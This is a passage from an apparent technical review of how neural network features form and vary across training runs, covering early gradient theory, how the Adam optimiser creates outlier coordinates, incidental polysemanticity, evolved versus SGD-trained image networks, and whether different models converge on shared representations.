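The output matrix also affects measurements of depth. The logit lens relies on this matrix, so a prediction may seem to move to an earlier layer between checkpoints only because the matrix has improved.

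### What the first gradients predict

One theory predicts the weights during the statistical phase directly from the training text. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer with attention but no MLPs, whose weights all start at or near zero. The paper calculates the largest term of the gradient, which determines how gradient descent first changes the weights.

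At the start, the output matrix multiplies everything by almost zero, so changing the layers before it has almost no effect on the error. The output matrix itself can learn from the first step. After s steps with learning rate η, it is approximately

W_O ≈ sη B, where B_ij = P(i)P(j|i) − P(i)/|V|

Here P(i) is the frequency of token i, P(j|i) is how often token j follows it, and |V| is the vocabulary size. So the model first learns which tokens follow which, as Ge and colleagues observed in Pythia.

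Once the output matrix is no longer zero, the value matrices, which determine what attention copies from other tokens, can reduce the error too:

V ≈ ½s(s − 1)η² ΦᵀBᵀ

The matrix Φ records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text, so it can link "fish" to "pond". The weights that determine where the model attends depend on both of these results and grow later still, roughly as s⁴η⁴. They also involve BᵀB, which links words that follow similar words, such as "happy" and "sad". The theory therefore predicts that the parts of a transformer learn in a particular order.

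It predicts no such order for layers. While the weights are tiny, each layer adds almost nothing to the residual stream, so all layers receive nearly the same input and their weights have the same leading terms. Differences between layers must come from the smaller terms the approximation omits, larger initial weights, or later training.

The proof assumes that each step uses the whole training set. For a three-layer network with 200-token texts and a learning rate of 0.005, it guarantees the approximation for only about five steps. The approximation lasted much longer when Im and colleagues trained this network in batches on simple children's stories. Over 100 epochs, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights never dropped below 0.998. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 after 100 epochs.

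Pythia-1.4B has MLPs and several attention heads per layer, so its weights can't be checked against the theory directly. The researchers instead compared the theory with which tokens the model treats as similar when it sees each token alone. Early in training, the similarities among its embeddings closely matched the theory in every layer. Those in its attention weights did too, except in the first layer. The match then weakened, starting in the earlier layers. This is evidence that the model's layers start out alike and specialise later, but it doesn't explain which feature ends up in which layer.

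### Early, shallow and simple

Simple features don't necessarily form early in training or in early layers. When a feature forms, which layer it forms in and how complex it is are separate questions, and few experiments address more than two of them.

Ge and colleagues and Bayazit and colleagues looked within a single layer and found that simple features appeared earlier in training than complex ones, even though all were at the same depth. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* found a similar order in a single layer of a recurrent network, which learned parts of speech early and continued to learn about topics later. Studies of finished models show how complexity varies with depth, for example with word assembly in the first layers and abstract patterns in the middle, but they don't show which layers learned first.

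In their vision experiment comparing training time with layer depth, Järve and colleagues found that the share of classified features specific to one class of image rose from 8 per cent at epoch 1 to 33 per cent at epoch 300. But a feature's type was not notably related to how it moved between layers. Features can therefore become more specialised during training without a corresponding move through the layers.

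*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) examined all three orders in an image classifier. Simple features dominated early in training, and complex ones emerged gradually. Simple features also tended to bypass much of the network through its residual connections. During training, the important features, those with the most influence on the network's decisions, became accessible at earlier layers. Complex features tended to be less important, so it is hard to tell whether importance or simplicity caused this shift. If importance is the cause, a complex feature that many decisions depend on should move to earlier layers, while a simple feature with little influence should stay where it formed.

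## Retrained networks: what depends on seed, optimiser and training path

Training the same network twice on the same data rarely produces the same weights. The runs usually start from different random weights, and they may also differ in the order of the data or in the *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. If an arrangement of features stays the same despite all these differences, the data or the task probably determines it, whereas an arrangement that varies depends partly on how the network was trained.

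### Coordinates that should not be special

Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Rotating the residual stream does not change what a transformer can compute, so one would instead expect features to point in arbitrary directions and spread over many coordinates.

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. They measured the *kurtosis* of each activation vector, which is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A vector in a random direction has a kurtosis of about 3. If one of 1,280 coordinates is 20 times the typical size of the others, the kurtosis rises to about 74. In the trained model it was far above 3, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they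 randomly rotated the activations. Rotation preserves the angles between features, so the high kurtosis must come from how the features line up with the coordinates.

LayerNorm, which treats coordinates individually, was one of two possible causes tested. When it was replaced with a version that gives the same result after any rotation, the model performed equally well and the extreme values remained.

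The other possible explanation was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so it might help to keep large features in their own coordinates. But rotating a trained model hardly changed its loss. Two other models had fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers throughout training. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one each time a layer read from or wrote to the stream. Both learned as well as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of about 3.

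In the model with one shared rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the layers use for their calculations. In the other model, they almost disappeared there too. So the effect is strong only when all the layers share the same axes, and the network doesn't need it to perform well. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimiser was the cause but did not test this directly.

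### Why Adam prefers some axes

Adam is the usual optimiser for transformers. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Each weight therefore gets its own scale. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (3, 1). In its first step, Adam divides each number by its own size, so it changes both weights by the same amount and moves at 45 degrees to the first axis. The gradient itself is at only 18 degrees. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient is (3.16, 0), Adam moves exactly along it. The direction of the step depends on the axes.

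*An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes two transformers that are rotated copies of each other. Because plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) always moves along the gradient, training both with SGD on the same data in the same order keeps their outputs identical at every step. With Adam, their outputs diverge.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran the comparison that Elhage and colleagues had left open. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. Its *excess kurtosis* (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD and momentum, which averages recent gradients. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

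Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, added a better control than SGD, which differs from Adam in more than its treatment of axes. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, calculates Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. It learns about as fast as Adam but should not favour the network's own coordinates. The table shows the kurtosis of GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters.

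| Optimiser | Other settings | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | modified attention, one shared scale | 140 |
| RMSProp | same | 71 |
| SGD with momentum | same | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | same | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | same | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary attention | 323 |
| OrthoAdam | a separate scale for each coordinate | 381 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | 188 |

The first five rows are strong evidence that Adam causes extreme values in these models, but the last three show that it isn't the only cause. Normalisation with a separate scale for each coordinate also treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. With ordinary attention, a head's attention weights must add up to one, so when no token is relevant to the head, it tends to attend to the first token. Modified attention allows the head to attend to nothing. In models trained for longer, OrthoAdam with ordinary attention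 reduced kurtosis from 142 to 20 at later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 at the first token.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found the same combination of causes in models with 1.4 billion parameters. They used Muon, an optimiser that treats a layer's gradient as a whole matrix. Muon writes the gradient as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ contains the amounts of stretching, and steps in the direction UVᵀ. Rotating G therefore rotates the step in the same way. Excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still 1,575 with Muon, partly because Adam continued to train the embeddings. It dropped to 0.04 when they also gave all coordinates one shared scale and added a trainable matrix next to the embeddings to spread out their large values.

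Lower learning rates produced fewer extreme values in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), as did a larger ε, which makes Adam's step sizes less adaptive. In *Beyond Outliers* (2025), higher learning rates increased the ratio of the largest to the median value with every optimiser tested.

It is less clear what the special coordinates represent. Kaul and colleagues note that the same coordinates are large for every input and suspect they carry no meaningful feature. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that sparse autoencoder features align with them. Both could be right if Adam determines which coordinates become large and the network then uses them to represent features.

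### Does the optimiser also change the angles?

Everything so far concerns where features lie relative to the coordinate axes. An optimiser could also change where they lie relative to one another, which would matter more for feature geometry.

There is indirect evidence that the choice of optimiser affects more than the axes a network uses. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compares the *stable rank* of weight matrices. To calculate it, square the amount by which a matrix stretches each direction, then divide the sum of these squares by the largest one. A matrix that stretches ten directions equally has a stable rank of 10, and one that acts on a single direction has a stable rank of 1. The matrices that Muon trained had a notably higher stable rank than those that Adam trained. Rotating a matrix doesn't change its stable rank, so a different choice of axes can't explain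 this difference. The paper also derives which solutions simplified versions of the two optimisers reach when several fit the data equally well. Adam's version keeps the largest single weight small, while Muon's keeps the largest amount of stretching small.

Weights that act more evenly on many directions might also spread features out more evenly, but the stable rank of a matrix doesn't determine the angles between features. Researchers could test this by training a language model with each optimiser to the same loss and comparing the Gram matrices of the vectors for the months. The co-occurrence theory predicts a circle in calendar order with both optimisers, though perhaps with ripples of different sizes.

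### Two features on one neuron

The random initial weights can change the angles between features even with the same optimiser. A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several unrelated features, usually explained by the network having more features than neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) show that such neurons can also form when there is a neuron for every feature, and call this *incidental polysemanticity*.

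Their earlier report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, uses an autoencoder much like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, except that each input contains exactly one feature and training adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the activations. This penalty favours using few neurons per feature.

A network with two neurons and two features could give each feature its own neuron, with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), or put both on the first neuron with opposite signs, as (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The ReLU removes the negative interference between opposite features, so both arrangements reproduce every input equally well and incur the same penalty.

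The initial weights decide between them. If a feature's vector has length L and doesn't interfere with the other vector, the size of each of its weights w changes at a rate proportional to

(1 − L²)|w| − λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term is larger for larger weights, while the penalty is the same for all. The larger weight therefore pulls ahead until the smaller one reaches zero. Suppose the vectors start at (0.8, 0.5) and (−0.7, 0.6). Their inner product is −0.26, so the ReLU removes the interference. In each vector the first weight is larger, and both features end up on the first neuron while the second stays unused. If the second vector had started at (−0.6, 0.7) instead, each feature would have its own neuron.

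If the two largest weights have the same sign, sharing causes errors, and training pushes at least one of the features off the neuron. With n features and m neurons, two given features have a 1/m chance of starting out strongest on the same neuron, and half the time the signs are opposite. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so one expects roughly

n² / 4m

shared neurons. For 256 features, this is 64 with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096. The researchers trained networks of these sizes and found about the predicted numbers. To expect less than one shared neuron, the network would need more than 16,000.

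This accident changes the angle between the two vectors, which is 180 degrees in one outcome and 90 degrees in the other, although the data, the task and the amount of room are identical.

The result depends on features never occurring together, because an opposite pair fails when both members are present. A commenter on the report predicted that sharing would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features could occur together. The researchers agreed that the assumption matters but considered it fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features seldom coincide. The penalty on activations is uncommon in practice, but it is needed here because nothing else would distinguish the neurons from any other axes.

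According to Shi and colleagues, noise can preserve shared neurons in the same way, and the paper also observes the mechanism in trained models. They point out that finding a polysemantic neuron isn't enough to determine its cause. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests splitting the neuron into two slightly different copies and training a little longer, hoping each will take over one feature. This would fix some neurons, but it wouldn't show why they were shared, because the extra copy also relieves a shortage of neurons.

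### The same skull drawn in two ways

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose training differed far more. Each network draws a single image. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour. Because the inputs form a grid, one can also draw each hidden neuron's activations as an image.

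One of the networks comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users chose parents from 15 images at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm produced the next generation by changing weights and adding neurons and connections. Nobody set a target in advance. One line of descent led to a nearly symmetrical skull. The researchers rewrote this network in ordinary layers, then trained a randomly reinitialised copy with SGD to reproduce the skull. The two networks' images look identical.

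The networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has 12 layers of irregular patches and shows no symmetry until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" means the network computes one regularity several times in separate places, and "entangled" means things that should be independent affect one another.

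To test the difference, the researchers changed one weight at a time across a range of values and redrew the image. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the image in ways that made no sense and usually broke the symmetry. They chose typical examples that showed each network at its best, and they published all the sweeps.

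The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways, when the researchers plotted principal components and changed the weights in random directions. Neither method depends on the choice of neurons as axes, so they could have revealed orderly features in the trained network that don't line up with its neurons. Networks with ReLUs gave similar results.

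The cause of the difference is much harder to identify. The final architecture isn't responsible, because both networks have the same layers and activation functions. But evolution started with small networks and enlarged them, people selected the images, and the target kept changing. Users presumably rejected many mutations that ruined an image, which would favour networks that tolerate changes to their weights, and the sweeps measure this tolerance. SGD applied no comparable pressure, since drawing each half of the skull separately gives the same error as drawing both halves with shared weights.

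These are also tiny networks trained on one image each, which Kumar and colleagues call a toy domain. The image shows the network's output for every possible input, so they treat it as a metaphor for everything a language model can do. However, a language model has to handle far more inputs than it could treat separately, which creates pressure to reuse calculations. One could test the effect of this pressure by training a single network to draw thousands of different symmetrical faces and checking whether symmetry appears in earlier layers.

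Evidence from language models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3's ability to add depended on the kind of object being added, which suggests separate mechanisms for one operation. They acknowledge that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that the mechanisms could stay separate even without visible errors, which makes behaviour a poor test of whether they are shared. Feucht and colleagues examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the same 28 neurons contributed to adding months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. At least for that calculation, a network trained by gradient descent did reuse its parts.

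### Do networks converge?

By contrast, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable. This applies even across different kinds of data, such as text and images, because they reflect the same world. Kumar and colleagues cite it as part of the belief that representations improve with scale.

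Huh and colleagues compare two models by checking whether they represent the same inputs as similar. For each input, they find the k nearest neighbours in each model's activation space and calculate the share that the two lists have in common. The alignment score is the average share over all inputs. With 1,001 inputs and k = 10, unrelated models would score about 0.01 and identical ones 1. On images paired with captions, better-performing language models had higher alignment scores with vision models.

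The score suits comparisons of feature geometry because rotations don't affect it and it works for spaces with different numbers of dimensions. But it can be high even when the overall shapes differ. Suppose one model places the 365 days of the year evenly around a circle, and another places them along an open line that breaks at New Year. With k = 10, only the ten days closest to the break have different neighbours, so the score is still 0.99.

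The nearest-neighbour overlap score can also be low when two networks do the same thing. In addition modulo 113, a network that uses the circle with frequency 1 places each number n next to n + 1 and n − 1. On the circle with frequency 14, the neighbours of n are n + 8 and n − 8. The ten nearest neighbours on one circle are all different from those on the other, so the score is 0. Yet both networks could add by the same method, and may use different frequencies only because their random initial weights differed.

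Agreement between models doesn't show why they agree. Large language models learn from similar text, so the co-occurrence theory would predict similar arrangements in all of them. Testing whether capability itself causes convergence would require comparing strong and weak models trained on the same data, and then strong models trained on data with less in common.

Another limit of alignment scores is that a high score at one layer doesn't show that the networks computed that layer's activations in the same way. The skull networks would score 1 at the output because their outputs are identical, but their earlier layers could still be organised differently.

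### When the instrument varies

Researchers often compare networks using sparse autoencoders, which are themselves trained from random starting weights. As He and colleagues note, Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with different seeds learn partly different features, even on activations from the same network. Some of the differences that researchers find between networks may therefore come from the autoencoders.

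This can happen when representations are curved. Suppose 150 character counts lie on the closed five-dimensional curve described earlier, and each dictionary covers it with five entries spaced 30 counts apart. If one dictionary's entries lie halfway between the other's, each entry is 15 counts from its best match, and the cosine between them is 0.65. If two entries must have a cosine above 0.7 to count as the same feature, the dictionaries would appear to share no features, although they describe the same curve equally well.

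A comparison between two networks needs a baseline from two dictionaries trained on the same network. If dictionaries for different networks agree as often as those for the same network, the comparison gives no evidence that the networks differ. Fitting one shared dictionary avoids having to match features between dictionaries, which is partly why He and colleagues chose a crosscoder. Comparing average activations for known inputs, such as the months, requires no dictionary.

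### What recurs from run to run

Properties that the data or the task singles out seem to recur across networks, such as the calendar order of month circles in language models from different companies and the waves in networks trained on modular addition. Features also sit at similar relative depths in two Qwen models of different sizes, and new features appear at similar points in training in Pythia models with different seeds.

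Chance and the training recipe matter more where several solutions are equally good. They affect which coordinates become large, which features share a neuron, and which frequencies a network uses for addition. Whether the network uses the clock or pizza method also depends on its design.

Most of the evidence for recurrence in language models comes from comparing models that differ in many ways at once, and the comparisons between seeds concern timing more than angles. A cleaner experiment would train ten copies of one language model that differ only in random seed, then compare the Gram matrices for months, years and animals at every layer. This would show how much of each family's geometry is the same in every copy, and whether the layer where it appears varies more than its shape.
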